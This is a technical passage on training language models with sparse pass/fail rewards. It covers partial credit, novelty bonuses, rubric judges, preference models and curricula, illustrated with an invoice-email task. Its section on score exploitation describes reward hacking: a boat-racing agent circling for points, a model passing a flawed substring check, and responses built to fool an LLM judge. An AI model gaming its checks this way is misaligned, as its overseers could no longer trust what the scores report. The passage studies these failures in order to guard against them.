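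Tuyls and colleagues first used the bonus without any training, to choose which outputs to check from a large pool. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this improved the number of checks needed to find a correct answer by over 50% on four of five tasks. Some weak models got no benefit or did worse, probably because their hidden states are less informative. The method also didn't help when the pool was sampled at high temperature, and the researchers suspect this is because incoherent answers looked novel. Choosing from a pool saves checks but not generation, so it suits tasks such as protein design, where a check can mean laboratory work, better than the invoice task, where a check takes almost no work.

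They then added the bonus to the reward during GRPO training. On the AIME 2024 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved as many problems with 80 attempts as the GRPO model did with 256. GRPO alone had reduced the base model's pass@k at large k. The bonus prevented this but slightly lowered pass@k at small k.

Because every attempt gets this bonus, it changes the policy even when a whole group fails. It favors the most unusual failure, which might be an email with a new layout or something off-topic, such as a soup recipe. If the program divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, shrinking the bonus doesn't reduce its effect in such a group, because the division scales it back up. *ExTra* (2026) avoids this by adding its bonus after the division. But it measures novelty against the six most recent correct responses to the same prompt, so it can't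 measure novelty before the first success.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, report what can happen when failures earn a novelty bonus. Training became unstable, since the model could raise its reward by writing novel garbage. Their bonus also comes from hidden states. A small network learns to predict the output of a second network whose random parameters never change, and its errors are largest on unfamiliar inputs. They pay this error as a bonus only if the answer is correct:

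reward = correctness + λ × novelty (if correct)

The full formula also includes a penalty for overlong answers, whether or not they are correct.

Even so, adding the bonus directly to DAPO slightly lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, from 45.6% to 45.1%. The wording of the answers became more varied, but a model can rephrase one strategy in many ways without solving anything new. The model trained with the bonus also scored below the original model on tests of general abilities, a decline that a reward for mathematics alone cannot detect.

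To solve this, they trained two copies of the model. The explorer copy got the novelty bonus, and a filter kept its shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 solutions in all. The student copy learned from these by supervised fine-tuning and then trained with the plain reward. With the same number of training steps as DAPO, this raised accuracy to 48.9%, and to 51.8% with several explorers and repeated rounds. Pass@64 rose from 74.6% to 83.0%. DAPO with four times as many steps reached only 47.3% accuracy and 76.2% pass@64.

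For the invoice task, an explorer could try unusual layouts without harming the model the customer will use. But its novelty bonus is zero until an email passes, so at p = 10^-6 it would still need to write about a million emails to find one that passes.

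## Giving partial credit, then withdrawing it

The methods so far that learn from the pass/fail check all need at least one email that passes. Partial credit lets the model start learning before any email passes. If each requirement is worth a tenth of a point, an email that meets six scores 0.6 and one that meets four scores 0.4, so the update can favor the first even though both fail.

### What partial credit adds

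Suppose again that the base model meets each requirement in half its attempts, independently of the others. The two ways of scoring then compare as follows:

| | Pass/fail | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Chance that eight emails all score the same | over 99% | 0.002% |

With partial credit, practically every group gives GRPO differences to learn from.

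Partial credit also rewards each requirement separately. Under the pass/fail check, including the telephone number affects the score only in the one email in 512 that meets the other nine requirements. If the share of emails with a telephone number rises by one percentage point, the average pass/fail score rises by 0.00002 and the average partial credit by 0.001, about 50 times as much.

This signal is noisy. An email with the telephone number scores 0.1 more on average than one without it, but the score from the other nine requirements has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the only email in a group with the number also has the wrong total, it may score below average, and the update then makes the model less likely to include the number. Such errors mostly cancel out over many groups.

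The six-digit combination lock shows how much partial credit can help. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened needs about half a million guesses on average. If the lock also displayed how many digits were correct, they could open it in at most 55 guesses by changing one digit at a time.

Partial credit can reinforce a part of the task only if the model sometimes gets that part right by chance. If the model gives the telephone number in one email in fifty, about 15% of groups of eight contain an email with the number. If it never gives the number, no email earns that tenth of a point. Once every email in a group meets the same nine requirements, all eight score 0.9, and the model learns no more from them under GRPO than from eight zeros.

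### Fading the hint

A simple way to withdraw partial credit gradually is to mix the two scores:

reward = w × partial credit + (1 - w) × pass/fail score

The weight w starts at 1 and falls to 0 during training. A passing email always scores 1, while a failing email that meets nine of the ten requirements scores 0.9w. Lowering w therefore widens the score gap between meeting nine requirements and meeting all ten, and narrows the gaps between the scores of failing emails.

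If the model could meet the tenth requirement without any trouble, it would have no reason to stop at nine, since 1 is more than 0.9. The danger comes when attempting the tenth puts the others at risk. Suppose the model can easily write an email that meets nine requirements but has no room for the telephone number within 120 words. To fit the number in, it has to use a terse layout that it hasn't mastered. One terse email in five passes, and the other four meet only five requirements each. The average rewards are:

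| w | Familiar layout, no telephone number | Terse layout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

While w is above 0.4, the email that never passes is the better choice, and training makes the terse layout less likely. To match that email, the terse layout would have to succeed 80% of the time at w = 1, but only about 4% of the time at w = 0.1.

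GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which interferes with gradually lowering w, the weight on partial credit. When every output in a group fails, each reward is w times the partial credit. The standard deviation is also proportional to w, so the division cancels w. Such a group therefore changes the model almost as much at w = 0.1 as at w = 1, and its effect disappears only when w reaches zero. To fade this effect gradually, the program can calculate one set of advantages from the partial credit and another from the pass/fail scores, then add them with weights w and 1 - w.

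The average reward is a poor measure of progress while w is falling. For a model that always meets nine requirements, it drops from 0.9 to 0 even if the emails don't change. The pass/fail success rate on invoices outside the training set is a better measure, and the final test should use it too. It is reasonable to start lowering w when the success rate reaches about 8%, the level suggested earlier for starting reinforcement learning. If groups with a passing email then become rarer, w is probably falling too fast.

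The opposite mistake is keeping w high for too long. The customer can detect it from the rates for individual requirements, if nine of them approach 100% while the rate for the telephone number falls from 2% toward zero. Lowering w then may not help, because the model has almost stopped writing the emails that the pass/fail score would reinforce. The customer should therefore save a copy of the model before each reduction in w, so that they can go back to it.

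### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Some added rewards never need withdrawing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified them in 1999 in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their theorem concerns an agent that moves through a series of states, such as positions in a game. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

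F = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent earns a bonus for moving to a more promising state and loses it again by moving back.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that an extra reward of this form leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Any extra reward that doesn't have this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. The proof idea is simple when γ = 1. The extra rewards along a path add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, because the potentials in between cancel. A task that ends must finish in a state with a potential of zero, so the total is the same for every path from a given start, and the ranking of the paths doesn't change.

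For the invoice email, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and Φ could be the share of requirements already met. Writing "$3,400" would then earn 0.1 immediately, but the potential returns to zero at the end of the email, which cancels all the credit gained. If we treat the whole email as one action, only the total credit matters, and it is the same for every email. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes this constant, so a group in which every email fails still provides no signal.

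Rewarding each token separately would not make the average policy gradient any larger. From any token onward, the new rewards sum to the original total minus Φ of the text so far. Since this potential depends only on what the model has already written, it acts as another reference score, which can reduce noise but does not change the average update. Potentials are more useful for methods that judge an action by the next few rewards. However, potentials estimated from the model's own later successes are all zero when no attempt succeeds.

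Ordinary partial credit does not have the form in the theorem, because it ranks some failed emails above others. In the invoice task, it still doesn't change which policy is best, because only an email that meets all ten requirements can score 1. But the theorem compares all possible policies, including one that always writes a perfect email. A model in training may be far from that policy and settle for meeting nine requirements, as with the terse layout, so the partial credit still has to end.

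### A warm-up for programs that never passed

The most direct test of partial credit followed by a strict reward comes from programming, where partial credit can be the share of tests a program passes. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of families of similar programming problems. Several families use the rules of Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers designed new puzzles and a small programming language for the factories, with instructions that remove tape from the front of a robot's strip or add it to the end. Because both the puzzles and the language were new, no model could have learned the solutions in pretraining.

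In the main experiment, each puzzle required a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The family had 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the small model that Qu and colleagues also used, had a pass@128 of zero. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, for a total of 768 programs.

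GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress. When the reward was the share of tests passed, it rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no program passing every test. Sun and colleagues then switched this partly trained model to the pass/fail reward, which amounts to cutting w from 1 to 0 in a single step. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved practically all the puzzles.

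The warm-up only needed to make success common enough for the model to learn from the pass/fail reward, not to teach it the task. Sun and colleagues put the success rate after the warm-up below 0.01% in one passage and below 1% in another. Even at 0.01%, if the model didn't improve at all, 450 steps would produce about 35 successes.

They call the sudden rise "grokking", meaning generalisation that appears abruptly after long training, and attribute it to the model discovering the key strategy. The one-parameter model of a single prompt produces a curve of the same shape, so the curve doesn't prove that anything sudden happened inside the model. It also shows the risk of stopping training too early. The flat stretch lasted more than a day at the reported speed of 1,000 steps in about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

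Sun and colleagues also found two ways to make the rise come earlier. One was to save successful programs and add up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. The other was to show the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue from there, but this made training less stable.

A warm-up can help even when the base model sometimes succeeds. On another Manufactoria family, where the starting success rate was low but not zero, 100 steps of partial credit made later pass/fail training faster and steadier. On a harder family called PREPEND, however, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed every test. Partial credit can still leave a model with no complete solutions if the parts it learns don't lead to one.

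The tests in a Manufactoria puzzle all depend on one algorithm. A program that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is correct, but contains nothing that helps find the pattern. This may be why rewarding the share of tests passed stopped helping so soon. The invoice requirements are closer to separate skills, so partial credit should take the model further. If it raises the pass rate on every requirement to 90%, pass/fail training can start without a long wait.

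### Rubrics for writing

It is harder for a program to check whether a complaint is polite than whether an email contains a total. To score qualities like politeness, researchers use a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model, the judge, applies to each text. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares rubric formats. Yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse. Written criticism captures more but is hard to turn into a number, and descriptions of several quality levels are a compromise between the two.

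Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used yes-or-no criteria. One version of their reward is a weighted share of the criteria met:

reward = (sum of a_j × c_j) / (sum of a_j)

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and a_j is the weight given to that criterion's importance. The reward is the partial credit from the invoice task when there are ten equal weights, and is pass/fail when there is only one criterion.

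"Rubrics as Rewards" used language models to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The best results came from giving the judge the rubric and asking for one overall rating, instead of scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores with fixed weights. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, this model scored up to 31% higher (relative) than one trained on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric. Using one generic rubric for all questions worked less well because it missed what each question required.

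Both models in that comparison learned from graded scores, so the 31% doesn't show an advantage over pass/fail rewards. Gunjal and colleagues also kept the weights fixed throughout training, leaving changes over time to future work.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, compared rubrics with pass/fail rewards on questions about images. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, their model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher with rubrics, depending on the training data. They also label some criteria essential and give zero to any response that clearly fails one of them, so minor successes can't make up for a serious failure. If all ten invoice requirements were essential, this rule would bring back the pass/fail check. If only the correct total were essential, polite emails with the wrong amount would score zero, but there would be more all-fail groups than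 with ordinary partial credit.

Rubrics can also guide the model before it writes. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) generated a rubric for each writing request and added it to the prompt. A language model proposed 15 to 20 qualities to judge, merged them into five to eight, and described the levels of performance for each. The researchers used these rubrics first to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, then as the reward for reinforcement learning. They discarded groups of responses that all had the same reward.

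With this method, Qwen3-4B's score on WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing requests, rose from 0.681 to 0.863. Four human experts also rated the trained model higher, with an average score of 0.708 compared with 0.546 before training. Most of the improvement on WritingBench came before reinforcement learning, which added only 0.047. The invoice prompt already lists its ten requirements, so adding a rubric would help less.

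The experiment closest to the invoice task is in *Autorubric*, because it counts the responses that meet every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each, using the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. After 25 training steps, the number of perfect responses to 81 held-out prompts had risen from 21 to 30. Scores improved most on style and format criteria, while some factual criteria remained unmet. Similar training on the invoice email could improve the layout without correcting the total.

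The real gain may be smaller, because Rao and Callison-Burch tested ten saved copies of the model on the 81 prompts and reported the best one. When they generated new responses and used a different judge, the average score rose by only 0.023, which could be chance. The average training score climbed from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the last two. A model that had learned to fool the judge would normally earn a higher training score, so the decline suggests unstable training.

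None of these rubric experiments was designed to test tasks where success is very rare. Rao and Callison-Burch's base model already gave a perfect response to 26% of the held-out prompts. The Manufactoria experiment is much stronger evidence about tasks that the base model almost never passes.

### Comparing two failed emails

People often find it easier to say which of two emails is better than to give each a score. Such comparisons can rank two failures and train a reward model, a program that predicts a score for any new email. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train agents in simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, and the reward model learned to predict their choices. Applied to emails A and B, its formula is

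probability that A wins = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the predicted score. Equal scores give each email an even chance, and a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to match the choices people made, and the agent then uses them as its reward.

Comparisons help only if the assessor uses more information than the sparse reward contains. If the assessor looked only at whether each invoice email passed, 99.8% of pairs would be ties, compared with about 18% if the assessor counted how many requirements each email met.

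In the game *Enduro*, players score by overtaking other cars, which an agent acting at random rarely manages. When Christiano and colleagues replaced the human assessors with a program that compared clips by their game scores, the agent had difficulty learning. Human assessors tended to favor any progress toward overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices outperformed A3C, a standard method that learned from the actual score. The human result comes from a single run, but it is plausible because the assessors gave partial credit that the game did not.

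In the invoice task, a reward model built from comparisons is still only a hint, because it may score a warm, well-organised email without a telephone number higher than a clumsy one that passes. Training can begin with its scores and then fade them out, as with the count of requirements.

### When the model exploits the score

Flaws in a hint matter more as training follows the hint more closely. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. A bonus based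 on potentials would have given the agent no net reward for going in circles.

An invoice checker can have similar flaws. Suppose it tests the sixth requirement, the quantity delivered, by searching for the characters "40". These characters also appear in "$3,400" and even in "$3,740", the total for 44 chairs. The model can then earn the credit without stating the quantity delivered, which leaves more words for other requirements. Fading the partial credit doesn't help if the final pass/fail check uses the same search.

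Mistakes by a language model acting as judge are harder to predict. Yu and colleagues' judge scored 95% of criteria correctly on ordinary responses. On responses designed to expose its weaknesses, it gave undeserved credit in 11.5% of cases when the response had no final answer, and in 18% when the response was a deliberate attempt to fool it. High accuracy on ordinary responses therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge will stay accurate once training favors whatever it scores highly.

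A judge's errors do the most damage when real successes are rare. Suppose one invoice email in a thousand succeeds, and the judge wrongly passes one failing email in a hundred. Among a thousand emails, the judge will pass about one good email and ten failures, so more than 90% of the rewarded emails are failures. If half the emails succeeded, only about 1% of those rewarded by the same judge would be failures. A judge that works well for a strong model can therefore steer a weak one toward failing emails from the first updates.

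Yu and colleagues reduced these errors by giving the judge less to decide. Where a criterion has a definite answer, their judge only extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct value, which the judge isn't given. The rate of undeserved credit for deliberate attacks rose from 18% to 22.4% when the judge was given the correct values. In the invoice task, a language model could extract the number of delivered chairs from the email, and a program could check that it is 40. An email that mentions only "$3,400" would then lose the credit.

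## Training on easier versions of the task

Besides giving partial credit, another way to get early successes is to keep the pass/fail score and make the task easier. If the prompt states only three of the ten requirements, and the base model meets each one half the time, one email in eight passes. About 66% of groups of eight emails then contain both passes and failures, compared with 0.8% for the full task.

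The easier emails help only if what the model learns from them carries over to the full task. Suppose training on three requirements raises the model's success rate on each from 50% to 95%, even when the prompt states all ten. The success rate on the full task then rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. Training on three other requirements raises it to 4.6%, and on three more to 31%, although the model has never trained on the full task. Researchers call a planned sequence of tasks like this a curriculum. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well the learning carries over.

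### Finding a path in a star graph

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a path-finding task on which the base model never succeeded. The task uses a star graph, which is a network with several branches running out from a central node. The prompt lists every connected pair of nodes by number, then names the centre and the node at the end of one branch. The model has to write the path between them, such as "4, 2, 7", and gets 1 for the correct path and 0 for anything else.

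The hard graphs had ten branches, with ten nodes on each path. A model that could follow any branch without error would be right one time in ten by picking a branch at random. The model failed constantly, which suggests that it also made mistakes along the branches.

Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on these graphs with four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation
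- VinePPO, which gives each step of an attempt its own advantage
- progress rewards, which also score steps but use a different model to judge them
- best-of-N-aware training, which aims for at least one success in N attempts (here eight)

All four ended with a success rate of zero. The two methods that score steps took about five times as long per update, so the researchers trained them for about five times longer, but their success rate stayed at zero. All four did learn to solve graphs with three branches and three nodes per path, which the base model already solved about 20% of the time. The methods therefore worked when the model had some successes to learn from.

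### Why rewards for single steps did not help

VinePPO estimates the value of an unfinished attempt by letting the current model finish it several times, three in this study, and averaging the rewards. The advantage of a step is

(value of the text after the step) - (value of the text before the step)

If every continuation fails, both values are zero and so is the advantage.

Suppose an invoice email covers the ten requirements one after another, and the model meets each with probability one half. After it meets the first, its chance of meeting the other nine is 1/512, so all three continuations fail more than 99% of the time and the correct step usually gets no reward. After nine correct steps the chance is one half, and at least one continuation would probably succeed, but only one email in 512 gets that far.

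Progress rewards can avoid this problem by having a stronger helper model finish the attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helpers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. With these helpers, steps had nonzero advantages about 50% and 60% of the time, but the trained model still failed on the hard graphs. Its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the helpers worked too differently from the model in training. A step that is useful to a helper may be useless to a model that doesn't know how to continue from it.

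Chance may have contributed too. If a helper succeeds 65% of the time both before and after a step, two estimates of that rate, each from three continuations, will differ about two thirds of the time. A nonzero advantage is therefore weak evidence that a step helped.

Best-of-N-aware training failed for another reason. For N = 8, its formula lowers the probability of each failed attempt with a weight between 7 and 8, which the researchers capped at 3 to keep training stable. When nearly every attempt fails, these reductions make up nearly the whole update. As with the fixed reference score, most of the probability they remove goes to other failing outputs, here often repeated characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model prevented the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero.

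### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data. When half the training graphs had five branches and five nodes per path, the model learned to solve about 85% of the hard graphs. The helper that scored 65% had trained only on the smaller graphs, which means much of the skill carried over without practice on the full task.

Two other easy sets did not help. In both runs, the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. With two branches and five nodes per path, it learned to explore two branches and then answer, which rarely works when there are ten branches. With five branches and two nodes per path, the answer is just the two nodes the prompt already names, so the model never has to search.

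An equal mix of all four kinds of graph did work, even though two of the four had failed on their own. The researchers therefore recommend including every available difficulty, since it is hard to know in advance which one will teach the right skill. They suggest that the useful skills were following a branch to its end, going back to the centre and trying the branches one by one. A model with these skills searches among a few branches, which are far fewer than all possible sequences of tokens.

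The study used one model and one artificial task, and the researchers leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

### How large a step the model can take

The size of the gap in difficulty between versions of the task also matters. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained models to multiply whole numbers, with a pass/fail reward for the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose above 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps.

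The researchers then mixed the lengths at random instead of starting with the easy ones. When the mix included every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths roughly in order of difficulty and made some progress even on nine digits. When it included only three, six and nine digits, the model never solved a nine-digit problem. Both mixes had the same hardest task, so the second probably failed on it because the lengths in between were missing.

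Their theory explains how easy tasks can open up harder ones. For a task of L steps in a simplified model, the gradient is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 - Δ)

where Δ is roughly the probability of getting a single step right. The factor Δ^L makes the gradient tiny when the whole task rarely succeeds. The factor 1 - Δ makes it small when the model hardly ever makes a mistake. If we treat Δ as the same for every length, the formula gives:

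| Steps in the task | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 0.9 | Δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 4 × 10^-31 | 0.000003 | 0.004 |

By the time Δ reaches 0.9, the ten-step task has a useful gradient and the three-step task still has a strong one, so training can move smoothly from one to the other. The hundred-step task needs Δ near 0.99, where the three-step task has little gradient left. If a mix contained only tasks of 3 and 100 steps, progress would become very slow before Δ was high enough for the hundred-step task to help.

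*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from easy examples in a task closer to school algebra. The model calculates the value of one variable from a set of equations. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mix of 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though none of its training problems were as hard as the test problems. Training only on very simple problems failed.

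A mix of difficulties is also more varied, which could have explained the gain. To check this, the researchers compared mixes with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Mixes that included simple problems still did much better.

### A contrary result from mathematics

Qu and colleagues tried the same remedy on competition mathematics and got the opposite result. They started with the 256 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times, and added problems that it solved about 30% of the time. Some of the results were:

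| Training problems | Success rate, hard set | pass@16, hard set | Success rate, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

Training on the easy problems made the model better at the AIME competition but worse at the hard set. In another test, problems that the base model solved about 60% of the time helped even less than those it solved 30% of the time.

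Part of the decline may come from fewer attempts at the hard problems, which made up only about a fifth of the largest mix. But that alone should have slowed progress on them from the start. Training on the mix with 256 easy problems instead gave faster gains at first, then levelled off below the run on hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, an effect known from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

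### How one task can hold back another

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Ray Interference* that learning can stall for long periods when improving on one task makes the model worse at another and the model also learns faster from tasks it already does well. A pass/fail reward meets the second condition because its gradient contains the factor p, the probability of passing.

Their simplest example has two prompts and two possible answers, A and B. A is correct for one prompt and B for the other. Each prompt has its own parameter, and a shared parameter favors A over B on both prompts, so a change that helps with one prompt hurts with the other. Let E be the success rate on the easier prompt and H the success rate on the harder one. Following the exact gradient of E + H changes them at the rates

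dE/dt = 2E²(1 - E)² - E(1 - E)H(1 - H)

dH/dt = 2H²(1 - H)² - E(1 - E)H(1 - H)

In each equation, the first term is what the model learns from the prompt itself and the second is the interference from the other prompt.

Suppose E starts at 30% and H at 1%. E rises at a rate of 0.086, while H falls at a rate of 0.0019, because the easy prompt pushes H down about ten times as strongly as the hard prompt pushes it up. H keeps falling until E(1 - E) shrinks to twice H(1 - H). By then E is above 99.9% and H is about 0.03%.

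From that point H can rise again, but it starts from a much lower rate and its own gradient is tiny. It takes about 3,600 units of time in all to reach 50%, compared with 54 if the model trains on the hard prompt alone. A chart of the average success rate would show a quick rise to one half, then a long flat stretch.

Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers has no such flat stretch in this example, even though the prompts still share a parameter. Its gradient lacks the factor p, so the hard prompt contributes the larger gradient from the start. With reinforcement learning, adding tasks can make the problem worse. In runs with eight competing tasks, Schaul and colleagues saw several flat stretches, each exponentially longer than the one before.

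An easy task can also help. If the shared parameter favored the correct answer on both prompts, the minus signs in the equations would become plus signs, and H would rise from 1% to at least 13% by the time E reached 99%. Whether easy practice helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the two tasks need similar changes to the model.

Qu and colleagues tested this by pairing one hard mathematics problem with one easy problem at a time. One easy problem had text similar to the hard problem's, and the other had very different text. The base model solved both easy problems about equally often. When it trained on the hard problem together with the dissimilar easy one, the model quickly mastered the easy problem but learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard one alone.

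It is unclear whether the related problem helped. According to the paper's main text, it slightly sped up learning, but according to a figure caption, the model needed many more steps than with the hard problem alone. Learning on a single hard problem also depends on when the first lucky success happens, so comparing a few runs could easily mislead.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The results most likely differ because the successful studies used tasks that the same procedure solves at several sizes. A model can follow a path of ten nodes in the same way as a path of five, and multiplying longer numbers repeats the steps for shorter ones. Two competition problems may share only the format of the answer. The slowdown with the unrelated problem supports this explanation.

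However, the easy task has to require the skill that the hard task needs. The graphs with two branches came from the same family as the hard ones but didn't help, because a shorter search was enough to solve them.

The gap in difficulty between the easy and hard problems may also have been too large in the mathematics experiments. The easy problems had success rates of about 30% or 60%, and the hard ones averaged less than 1%. Qu and colleagues did not test problems in between, such as those with a 5% success rate. The result was worse with the 60% problems, which fits this explanation but would also fit interference alone.

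The studies also had different starting points. Training on the hard graphs alone achieved nothing, so any skill that carried over was a gain. Training on the hard mathematics problems alone already reached 13.6%, so training on easy problems helped only if it raised that score. Interference can also do more harm when training on the hard task already produces some successes.

The models and budgets differed as well. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was already good at mathematics, so training on easy problems may mostly have made it more reliable at methods it knew. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the graph study probably had more basic skills to learn. No experiment varies these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

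### A curriculum with some teaching

Cai and colleagues did get good results from a curriculum in mathematics, but they added help from a stronger model. They sampled up to 256 answers to each of about 1,950 training problems, repeated this with three random seeds, and sorted the problems by the average number of attempts before the first correct answer:

| Level | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1 |
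| Medium | 2 to 8 |
| Hard | 9 to 32 |
| Frontier | 33 to 256 |
| Beyond | no success in 256 |

In each round of training, the researchers measured the levels, fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model, and then ran GRPO on a chosen range of levels. The teacher's solutions were for Frontier and Beyond problems close to the limit of what the model could solve. After three rounds, they tested the model on two AIME competitions and MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

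The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts each. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but the trained models also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved. Results varied by model, and for Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning had a higher success rate on MATH500 (46.2%) than the curriculum (34.4%).

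These results don't show how much the choice of problems helped, because every round also included the teacher's solutions. A few demonstrations can make a large difference by themselves, as they did on NarrativeQA. Separating the two effects would take one run with only the teacher's solutions and another with only the curriculum.

The order of the problems also probably doesn't explain the gains, because most runs did not go steadily from easy to hard. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained only on Beyond problems in the first round and on every level in the third. Qwen3-8B used the same range in all three rounds. The more useful lesson is to measure difficulty again after each round, because problems change level as the model improves. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of Beyond problems fell from 113 to 45.

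### Building easier invoice emails

The invoice task should suit this method better than a set of unrelated mathematics problems, because the easier emails can use the same facts and checks as the original task. The customer still has to make sure that the easier emails require the same skills.

The simplest change is to set fewer requirements but leave all the facts in the prompt, so the model still has to find the purchase order number among the other numbers. If the prompt contained only the facts the email needs, the model could learn to copy everything it sees, much as it learned a simple lookup on the graphs with two nodes per path.

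An easier version with fewer requirements should also have a lower word limit. Almost any email with three facts fits into 120 words, so the model would need a limit of about 40 words to practice writing concisely. The model should also still have to calculate the total. An easier invoice could have 4 chairs at $10 each, but giving the $40 total in the prompt would remove the multiplication.

Requirements that the model rarely meets, such as giving the telephone number, need tasks of their own. Adding two requirements that the model meets half the time each would cut the share of groups of eight outputs with at least one success from 15% to 4%. Once the model gives the number regularly, the customer can combine it with other requirements.

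Another option is to change the format. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took mathematics problems that a model had failed 64 times and rewrote them in easier formats, which raised the model's accuracy. After fine-tuning on correct answers, the model also did better on the original versions. The problems and answers were the same, so some of the gain could come from memorization. For the invoice task, an easier format could be a finished email with blanks for the names and figures. The model would practice choosing the right facts, but not fitting them into a short email.

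The number of requirements can then grow as the model improves. If it meets each one independently and at the same rate, the success rates are:

| Requirements | 50% each | 70% each | 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 34% | 73% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 8% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 35% |

The exact success rate matters little between about 8% and 92%, because at least roughly half the groups of eight or more outputs will contain both successes and failures. A model that meets each requirement 50% of the time should therefore start with three requirements. At 70% it can learn from five or even seven, and at 90% it can learn from the full task.

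A mix of three, five, seven and ten requirements is a reasonable default, because it leaves no large gap in difficulty and the customer doesn't have to guess the right level. The share of easy emails should fall as the model improves. Once it passes nearly every email with three requirements, those emails use up attempts without teaching it much, and the mathematics results suggest that too many easy tasks can slow progress on hard ones. A few should stay in the mix to show whether the model can still pass them.

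### When the reward stops at the easy tasks' share

With half easy tasks and half full ones, an average reward that levels off at 0.5 is a warning sign. The average is

(share of easy tasks × their success rate) + (share of full tasks × their success rate)

so it equals 0.5 when the model passes every easy task and no full one. This happened with both of the unhelpful graph sets. With three easy levels and the full task in equal parts, the same failure would produce an average of 0.75, which looks like good progress.

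An average of 0.5 can also mean that the model passes half of each kind, which would be excellent for further training. The customer therefore needs to record the success rate for each level separately.

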